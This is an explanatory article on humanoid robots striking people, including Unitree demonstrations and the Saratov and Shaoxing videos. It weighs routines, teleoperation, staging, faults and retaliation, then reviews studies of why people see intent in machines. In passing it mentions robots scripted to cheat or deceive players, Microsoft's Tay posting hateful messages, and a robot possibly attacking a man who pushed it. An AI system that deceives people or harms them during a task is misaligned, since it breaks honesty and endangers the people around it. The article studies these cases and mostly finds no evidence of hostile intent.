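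Small errors in a robot's steps can add up and move it towards the audience. If each of 60 steps takes the robot 2 cm further forward than planned, it finishes 1.2 metres closer to the front row. A Unitree robot may have drifted in a similar way in Shaanxi province on 21 March 2026. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* describes the robot approaching the audience with its arms swinging and striking a young boy in the face as it spun.

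Mint also mentions a robot in Shenzhen that tripped over a step while dancing to "Billie Jean", recovered, kept dancing and then fell in the same spot. A performer who had noticed the step would probably have avoided it the second time.

The worst reported injury was to a five-year-old girl at the Xiangyang Science and Technology Museum in Hubei province. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) says that a Unitree robot kicked her in the face during a martial arts demonstration and that she lost four teeth. Her family reached a settlement with the museum's operator. An AI system wrote the OECD summary, so its details need checking against local reports.

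If the robots in Urumqi and Xiangyang were following their routines, these were accidents without a malfunction. They may also have involved misuse by the organisers. El Español's *La sorprendente agilidad de este robot humanoide chino* (2026) reproduces a post from 4 January 2026 in which Unitree asked users to "keep a safe distance" from its robots. An organiser who runs a kicking routine within reach of children ignores that request. However, the video attached to the post shows a robot doing a flying kick close to a Unitree employee, which weakened the message.

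On 8 October 2026, the Colombian streamer Westcol was showing a dancing humanoid robot to a live audience in Medellín when the robot's arm hit the back of his head and knocked him over. He wasn't seriously hurt, according to *Человекоподобный робот за $100 000 ударил человека, разбил стекло и рухнул* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.com. The robot later smashed a glass display case, fell and lay twitching.

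The preliminary explanation was that the robot had been dancing with too little awareness of nearby objects. It struck the glass case much as it had struck Westcol, as one would expect if it wasn't distinguishing between people and furniture. The site calls the robot a G1 but prices it at more than $100,000, several times what a basic G1 costs, so it may be a different model.

The least documented incident involved a robot that had to be removed from a California restaurant in 2026. Infobae reports in one sentence that a machine similar to Unitree's had moved erratically at an event organised by Disney. It doesn't name the restaurant, mention injuries or suggest a cause. A dance in a cramped room, a fault or a clumsy operator could each make a robot's movements look erratic, so the incident can't support any claim about what the robot was doing.

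### Why the robot can't simply switch itself off

Some robot arms stop when they touch a person, which they can do safely because the base holds the arm up when the motors stop. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep making corrections. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, points out that cutting the power on contact can make the robot fall, while keeping the motors on so it can recover can leave a faulty program in control of powerful limbs.

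The fall is dangerous in itself. If a robot of height *h* topples stiffly, like a plank, the top of its head reaches the floor at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{3gh}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a G1, which is 1.32 metres tall, this is about 6.2 metres per second, or 22 km/h. For an H1 it is about 7.3 metres per second. A robot with limp joints would partly fold up and land closer to its feet, so its head would usually hit more slowly, but 35 kg would still come down on anyone standing against it.

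Engineers can program a robot to stop without falling. The program can abandon the kick and run only the balance controller, so that the robot stands still. It can also lower the robot into a crouch before cutting the power, or let the arms go slack while the legs hold the robot up. All of these methods need a working balance controller, so they would have been little use to the men beside the H1 if its balance controller was the problem. The frame protected them, because a hanging robot can lose power without falling.

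Training a robot to protect itself in a fall, as Shi and colleagues did, doesn't necessarily protect bystanders either.

Keeping people at a distance is more dependable. A G1 that drifts 1.2 metres towards the audience and then topples forward can reach about 2.5 metres from its intended position, so a barrier one metre away would not be enough. Robots can also fall with every motor running. Mint reports that Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg when it failed a side flip in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026.

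### Kicks with a person or a narrow goal behind them

Teleoperation can produce an apparent attack, as it did when a G1 kicked its operator in the groin in December 2025. Notebookcheck explains that the man was wearing a motion-capture suit and that the robot was copying his kicks and punches. It missed a turn, kicked him and then imitated his reaction. The imitation is good evidence that the robot was still copying him, since an attacker would have had no reason to double over when he did.

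The blogger who posted the video blamed a technical delay. If the robot runs half a second behind the operator, it can kick after the operator has moved in front of it. He thought the delay could eventually fall to 0.1 seconds. Global Times' *Unitree responds to Musk-commented G1 robot ‘vicious kick’ video* reports that Unitree instead pointed to a program developed by the buyers and said it had supplied only the hardware. Both statements could be true, since the buyers' program may have caused the delay. Neither the blogger nor the company suggested that the robot had chosen a target.

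In February 2026, a Unitree G1 getting up after a fall kicked someone in the nose, causing heavy bleeding. Eren Chen, who shared the footage, wrote that the robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up". He didn't show that he had examined its training, and he may have had an interest in criticising Unitree, since Futurism reports that he claims to work for Booster Robotics, another robot company.

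His explanation is still reasonable. If the scoring rewards a robot for standing and doesn't account for people, the robot can learn to swing its legs even when people are in the way. The injury would then be a side effect. If somebody had been holding the robot down, the same movements could easily have looked like a struggle to escape.

### The shop robot in Saratov

The case that looks most like retaliation happened in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. A customer shakes hands with a shop assistant and offers his hand to a humanoid robot called Syoma, which does not take it. He shoves the robot, and it wobbles. A few seconds later it takes up a fighting stance and advances on him, kicking and punching. Two employees grab it. The news site Charter 97 reports that the struggle ended when one of them pressed the power button on the robot's back.

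The shop said in an Instagram post on Wednesday 2 September 2026 that the incident had happened the day before, while Novinky's *Zákazník v ruském obchodě strčil do humanoida, ten zaútočil* dates it to the end of August. No report describes an injury. The maker has given no explanation, and reporters haven't established the robot's model.

The shop's statement is more advertising than explanation. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* quotes the shop as saying that Syoma was undergoing an "emotional reboot" and that the customer got away with a fright and perhaps a new iPhone. The shop regularly publishes comic videos with the robot, including a series in which it goes on a date.

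Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) notes that the shop released the footage, which added to suspicions of a stunt. iXBT.com points to the shop assistant's calm. Neither clue is decisive, because a shop that makes comic videos would probably publish a real malfunction too, and somebody who works beside a robot every day may not be easily alarmed by it.

The tests of intention give little support for thinking that Syoma was resisting anyone. A shove isn't an order, so the robot had nothing to resist at first. It kept moving when the employees held it, but a stored routine would also continue until somebody stopped it. Nobody reported giving it a spoken or electronic command to stop.

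Hostility is harder to dismiss, because the robot advanced on the man who had pushed it. Balance recovery explains this poorly, since a robot pushed from the front would normally step backwards. *China’s humanoid robot withstands martial arts kicks in viral ‘violence test’ video* (Ngo, 2025) describes a G1 that swayed and at times lost its footing as a researcher gave it about nine strong kicks. Kiến Thức suggests that a disturbed sensor or a miscalculation could send a robot the wrong way. That might explain a step or two towards the customer, but hardly a fighting stance.

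The delay of several seconds also suggests that a separate command started the fighting movements, because a balance controller reacts within a fraction of a second. The command could have come from an operator, a prearranged script or a slower program that chooses the robot's actions. Open Magazine's *Push a robot, get a kick?* says that the robot moved almost immediately, but most other accounts describe a delay.

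A longer version of the footage might show whether the robot turned to follow the customer when he stepped aside. If it did, that would be evidence that he was a target, but either the robot's software or a remote operator watching the shop could have chosen him. The log of commands sent to the robot would show which.

To retaliate on its own, the robot would have had to connect the push with the man, locate him and select an attack because of it. A movement policy that receives only tilt and joint angles can't do that. A system combining a camera with a language model might, and the shop may well use a language model for Syoma's conversations with customers. But as in the BB gun video, a chatbot that supplies a robot's words doesn't necessarily control its limbs. To test for retaliation, researchers could use a pole to shove the robot from behind a screen while another person stood in front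 of it. If the robot attacked the person in front, or threw the same punches at empty air, it wouldn't be retaliating against whoever pushed it.

### The engineer in Shaoxing

On 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, in eastern China, kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand without hurting him. According to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), the engineer started the robot's program, and within seconds the robot made some rapid movements, turned towards him and kicked. He got out of the way, recovered the remote and moved off. The robot then leaned forward in what looked like a martial arts bow.

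Reports disagree about almost everything else. Khaama Press says the incident happened at a live public demonstration. HuffPost Greece places it in a laboratory, attributes the robot to Unitree and says the object that went flying was a phone. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Libero 24x7's *Cina, robot fuori controllo* says the engineer was Eren Chen and that he released the video himself. Chen also shared the clip of the bloody nose in February, so the article may have mistaken him for the engineer because he shared the video.

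The cause is also disputed. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) says the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor, but Khaama Press says neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause. RT doesn't name the developers, and an explanation that offers two possible faults sounds more like a guess than the result of an inspection.

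The robot that kicked the remote control out of the engineer's hand then carried on with the demonstration, as the Bulgarian site Taralezh points out, and ended with a bow. If it had been freeing itself from control, one would expect it to use its freedom. There is no report that the engineer had told it to stop before the kick. An ordinary explanation for the remote being hit first is that people usually hold one in front of their body, where a kick from the front would reach it before anything else.

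News reports disagree on the order of the kicks, which matters more than they suggest. In Khaama Press's version, the engineer avoids the first kick and the second hits the remote. In RT's version, the first kick hits the remote and he dodges the second. Khaama Press's order could mean that something had adjusted the robot's aim to his new position, though he might also have stepped into the path of the next programmed kick. RT's order would give no sign of adjusted aim.

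Anyone with access to the robot could find out whether the engineer's position had mattered by running the program again in an empty room.

### Weighing the explanations

The Saratov and Shaoxing videos are compatible with several explanations, though not equally.

| Explanation | Saratov | Shaoxing |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed routine | Fits the fighting stance and punches, but something had to start the routine after the push | Fits best. The kicks followed the start of a program, and the bow looks like its ending |
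| Teleoperation | Fits the pause and the advance on the customer. Nobody has shown or ruled out an operator | Possible, since the engineer had a remote and could have sent a wrong command |
| Staging | Likely, given the shop's other videos and its joking statement | Possible, but with less evidence than in Saratov |
| Fault | Could have started a stored routine, but doesn't explain the fighting movements by itself | Could have turned a normal routine in the wrong direction |
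| Retaliation | Fits the order of events, but nobody has shown that the robot could identify who pushed it | Fits poorly, because no report describes a provocation |

Some of these explanations can be true together. The best single explanation of the Saratov video is probably that the people in the shop staged it by having an operator start a programmed routine at the right moment. In Shaoxing, the engineer was most likely standing too close to a robot running a routine, and a fault may have turned it towards him.

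Neither video rules out a hidden operator, a staged scene or a fault. The Saratov video doesn't strictly rule out retaliation either, because nobody outside the shop seems to know what was controlling the robot. But retaliation requires abilities that nobody has shown the robot to have, whereas humanoids that perform fighting routines and obey remote controls are already on sale.

The footage also can't rule out an operator unknown to the owner. Libero's *Il calcio improvviso e il drone che vola via* mentions UniPwn, a set of security flaws that could let someone else take control of a robot. The article is about a G1 in a helmet and boxing gloves that kicked a hopping drone out of a demonstration area at IROS 2026, a robotics conference. Neither the robot's maker nor the drone's has commented, and the video doesn't show whether an operator, the robot's own software or a balance reflex caused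 the kick. No report on Saratov or Shaoxing gives evidence of hacking, but an investigator would have to check for it before concluding that either robot had acted on its own.

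## Why people see intent in a robot's movements

The robot in the Saratov video can easily seem to lose its temper with the man who pushed it. Nobody has published the robot's command log, so such impressions would be valuable evidence if they were reliable. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how readily people form these impressions, beginning with experiments that used cardboard shapes.

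### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs, moved slightly between exposures.

The researchers asked the first group, 34 women, just to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. The remaining woman wrote about shapes and openings, but by the end she was calling the large triangle "he".

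A second group of 36 were told to treat the shapes as people and then answered questions about their characters. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. Thirty-four said the large triangle broke the walls of the rectangle out of anger or frustration that the others had escaped. Because this group was told to see the shapes as people, its answers are weaker evidence than the first group's that people see intent without prompting, but they show how closely people can agree about what the intent is.

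Heider and Simmel traced these impressions to particular movements. The triangles seemed to fight because they moved suddenly into each other. The large one seemed to win because it struck more often, drove the small one back and kept hitting it when it was motionless against a wall. A robot arm that keeps pressing on a trapped worker gives onlookers a similar cue.

A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the others had come to kill. In another, it was a father who hardly fought back. The order of events therefore affects who seems to be the aggressor. A short clip of the Saratov video that began after the shove would seem to show an unprovoked attack.

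The viewers were partly right to see a plan in the film, but the plan belonged to the person who had arranged the movements to look like a chase and a fight, not to the triangle. Later research also relies heavily on this one film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many researchers were still using the original black-and-white version 75 years later.

### Robots that cheat

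Robots can produce the same effect. In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues at Yale had a humanoid robot called Nico play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each participant. It played fairly with some people, but with others it announced that it had won rounds it had lost, or changed its hand to the winning gesture. Hart, one of the researchers, explains in the teaching slides *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that the team had programmed the robot to cheat.

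*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that people talked more to the cheating robot, which Short's team took as a sign that they saw it as an agent, something that acts intentionally. The effect was greater when the robot changed its gesture than when it only announced the wrong result. A false announcement could be an error, but a late change of gesture looks like an attempt to win.

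Yasuda and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment by Alexandru Litoiu and others, in which the robot sometimes changed its hand to win, tie or lose. People were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win. The robot changed its hand in all three cases, so the impression depended partly on how the change affected the player. A robot's kick may likewise look more deliberate when it hits a child than when it hits nothing.

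Yasuda and colleagues then tested whether other rude behaviour had the same effect. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, played 30 rounds against a small humanoid called NAO. After two of its losses, the robot cheated, swore, insulted the player or, as a control, stretched its hand, depending on the group. The researchers calculated the share of each player's speech that came in those two rounds.

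| Robot's behaviour | Average share of the player's words |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 35% |
| Insulted the player | 15% |
| Swore | 10% |
| Stretched its hand | 7% |

The robot's cheating, insults and swearing all provoked strong emotional reactions. In the survey after the game, only the cheating group was significantly more likely than the control group to describe the robot as an agent. But the cheating group did not differ significantly from the groups that heard insults or swearing, so the study does not show that cheating has a stronger effect than they do.

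An experimenter was operating the NAO from a computer outside the room, and a script had fixed when it would cheat. The players, perhaps like Alpha's audiences, still credited the robot with intentions.

A robot can seem dishonest without a face or a human shape. *Scammed By Robots*, a 2025 study of 48 people by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, used two robots that looked like desk lamps. Participants bet chocolate coins on the position of a card. One robot acted as the dealer, and the other recommended a card by pressing a button. The adviser was right nine times, but for one group it was wrong in the final double-or-nothing round, and they lost everything they had won.

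People in that group perceived the bad advice as deception. They thought worse of the adviser and, at least temporarily, of robots in general. But the two robots had also turned towards each other after the loss and made a gesture that an animator had designed to look triumphant. The experiment can't show whether the bad advice alone would have caused these reactions.

People may not judge robots exactly as they judge one another. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), 179 people watched videos of the board game Battleship and rated the players' intentionality on a seven-point scale. Some players cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. Cheating raised the average rating from 5.0 to 5.8 for a human player and from 4.9 to 5.3 for a robot. The difference between these increases could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the researchers suspected that the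 question had confused people. Still, the robot scored almost as high as the human when neither cheated.

Expressive gestures may make a robot's mistakes seem more personal. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes a Drexel University experiment with Pepper, a robot with a humanoid upper body. Errors reduced people's trust whether or not Pepper used social gestures. When Pepper used them, people seemed to treat its errors more like wrongs done by a person than like technical faults. This second result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

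### Whom people blame

People can blame a robot without thinking it meant harm, just as they blame faulty brakes for a crash, so studies of blame are only indirect evidence about perceived hostility. In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues studied whether people would hold a humanoid robot accountable for an unfair ruling. Ullman and colleagues cite that work as evidence that people do hold robots accountable for moral harm.

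Malle, Scheutz and two other researchers reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (2016) that a robot's appearance may affect how people assign blame. Their online participants read about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless somebody switched it to a side track, where it would kill one. The decision-maker was a repairman, a repair robot or a stationary AI system. The repair robot's description was always the same, but a drawing showed it as either mechanical or humanoid.

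In the first experiment, 633 people rated blame on a slider. When the story used neutral wording, they gave the repairman an average of 47.9 points for switching the train and 27.8 for leaving it alone. They blamed the mechanical robot less for switching (24.0) than for doing nothing (31.4). Like the repairman, the humanoid received more blame for switching, by about 10 points.

The direct comparison between the two robots, however, was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and a second experiment with 941 people failed to reproduce the original pattern. A third, with 423 people, found a difference in the same direction as the first, but it fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). The studies give a reason to suspect that a humanoid shape makes people more likely to judge a robot as they would a person, but they don't establish it.

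The story also told participants that the robot "decides" what to do, so the experiments could show how people judge a robot's decision, but not whether they would wrongly see a decision where the machine had made none. Between 23% and 36% of participants, depending on the experiment, rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent at all.

Describing a robot as autonomous can also shift blame towards it. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* summarises a North Carolina State University study in which 164 people considered workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. Participants usually blamed the human when told that the human was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it.

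In the Uber case, by contrast, prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, who was monitoring the car. This doesn't contradict the study, because a court can't sentence a machine even if survey participants blame it. The study suggests that a company could benefit from describing its robots as autonomous, since the public may then look less closely at the people running them.

People sometimes hold humans, rather than the robot, responsible for what a robot does. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) reports on a study of robot deception in which participants disapproved most when a robot concealed what it was capable of, and tended to blame its developers or owners. The researchers cautioned that more realistic experiments are still needed to test these reactions.

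### News coverage of robots

A headline about a robot "attack" might make people even more likely to see intent in a robot's movements, as Ron Chrisley feared after the Volkswagen death. Researchers have studied what newspapers print about robots and how articles affect readers, but neither of the two most relevant studies tested the word "attack".

In *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, Brantner and Saurwein (2021) analysed 1,176 Austrian news items about automation from 1991 to 2018. They scored each item's attitude to the technology from −2 (negative) to +2 (positive). The 666 items on robotics were the most positive, averaging 0.58, while those on algorithms averaged 0.01. A risk was mentioned in 32% of the robotics items, compared with 61% of those on algorithms.

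Stories of robots turning on people are therefore not typical of press coverage of robots, at least in Austria up to 2018, though readers may remember them better than positive ones. Coverage can differ in other countries and on other topics. Brantner and Saurwein cite a study which found that most American newspaper articles about robotic surgery between 2010 and 2015 were negatively biased.

Only 7% of the robotics items assigned responsibility for a problem or its solution. Across all the technologies, about 45% of such claims assigned it to industry, and industry itself made half of those. But the researchers' categories covered only people and institutions, such as companies, politicians and individual users. An article that blamed the robot would not have fitted any of them, so the study can't be used to estimate how often newspapers blame robots.

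Brantner and Saurwein describe one study that addressed blame more directly, although it concerned software. In 2016 Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after it began posting hateful messages. Sara Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues found that international news coverage blamed the program's code or its interactions with users, and named Twitter users as responsible more than twice as often as Microsoft.

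In an experiment reported in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave each of 1,151 people in Germany one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people. The articles presented the robots' effect on jobs, workers' autonomy or safety either positively or negatively. The positive safety article said robots could reduce severe injuries by 30%, and the negative one said they could increase them by 30%.

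The articles only slightly affected opinions of robots in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that working with such robots carries significant risks averaged 3.37 after a negative article and 3.01 after a positive one. Confidence that the robots are safe averaged 4.20 after a negative article and 4.44 after a positive one. People who saw high risks gave less weight to the benefits when judging the robots' overall value after a negative article, but not after a positive one.

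Chrisley's worry is plausible, but these studies don't confirm it. None of the articles described a robot attacking anyone, and the researchers did not ask readers whether robots mean harm. The positive and negative versions also made opposite factual claims, so a reader who became more worried after learning that injuries might rise was responding to information as well as tone. Researchers could test the worry directly by giving two groups the same account of the Tesla injury, with "attacked" in one version and "struck" in the other, and then asking whether the robot had meant to hurt the engineer.

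### How much an impression is worth

An impression of hostility is useful evidence only if people form it more often when a robot is hostile than when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact. If *H* means that the robot was hostile and *I* means that an observer had the impression of hostility, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid I)}{P(\text{not } H \mid I)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(I \mid H)}{P(I \mid \text{not } H)}$$

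Suppose the odds that a robot in a video is hostile are 1 to 999 before anyone watches it, and that viewers would see an attack in 95% of videos of hostile robots and in 60% of videos where a stored routine happens to hit somebody. The impression of an attack is then very weak evidence of hostility, because it multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, which raises them to roughly 1 to 631.

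A log would be stronger evidence if it showed that the robot repeatedly changed direction to follow one person while no operator was connected. If this would happen in 90% of hostile cases and 1% of others, it multiplies the odds of hostility by 90, to about 1 to 11. Hostility would still be unlikely, but the case would need investigating.

These percentages are invented, and the experiments can't provide real ones because none of them included a hostile robot. The experiments show that false impressions are common, so the second number in the fraction is high, but they don't directly measure the first number.

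People's impressions can still be informative, however. Gray and Breazeal (2015) built a robot that planned its actions to change what a human opponent in a game was thinking. Participants were more willing to attribute mental states to a robot with this ability. Their impression matched something in the program, which suggests that observers can sometimes detect real differences between machines.

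Agreement among many viewers is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Thirty-five of 36 women described a piece of cardboard as aggressive because they had all seen the same movements and interpreted them in the same way. Something similar applies when twelve million people watch one clip of a thrashing robot, and footage from a second angle would be more informative than more views of that clip.

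The same formula shows that it is also a mistake to conclude that a robot is harmless because people see intent everywhere. That tendency is a good reason to ignore viewers' impressions of a video, but in the example, the impression slightly raised the odds of hostility. To conclude that the robot had no hostile aim, an investigator needs evidence about the machine itself.

### When it helps to describe a machine's goal

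Dennett's defenders could reply that people attribute goals because it works. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chases" to summarise their film because a description only in geometrical terms would have been too complicated to follow. If naming a goal is the shortest accurate way to describe what a machine does, leaving it out would make the machine harder to understand.

The reply is right that a goal can describe a film well, but the same goal may not predict the next film. "It wants to catch the disc" described the original film well, but somebody could film the large triangle making the same movements with no disc to catch.

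Such a description helps an investigator with some machines but not others. Attributing a goal to the die-casting robot adds nothing to what an investigator can learn from its stored program. It is more useful for the robot dog, which runs on a language model. Nobody can predict the model's actions by reading its billions of parameters, but "it is trying to finish its patrol" at least suggests what to test.

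Attributing a goal to a robot can also help rule out hostility. The video of a G1 kicking somebody in the nose while getting up off the floor fitted both "it was trying to stand" and "it was trying to hurt him", but only the first explanation predicts the same leg movements with nobody nearby. An investigator should write down such predictions before running the test, because people can explain almost any result afterwards with a story about the robot's motives. Viewers could see the bow in Shaoxing as the end of a routine, an apology or mockery, depending on what they already believe.

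Witnesses can still help if investigators ask them about movements instead of motives. A witness who says "It went for him" is interpreting the movement. Investigators can ask whether the robot turned before or after the man moved, how far apart they were, and whether it stopped when he left its path, then compare the answers with a video or a log.
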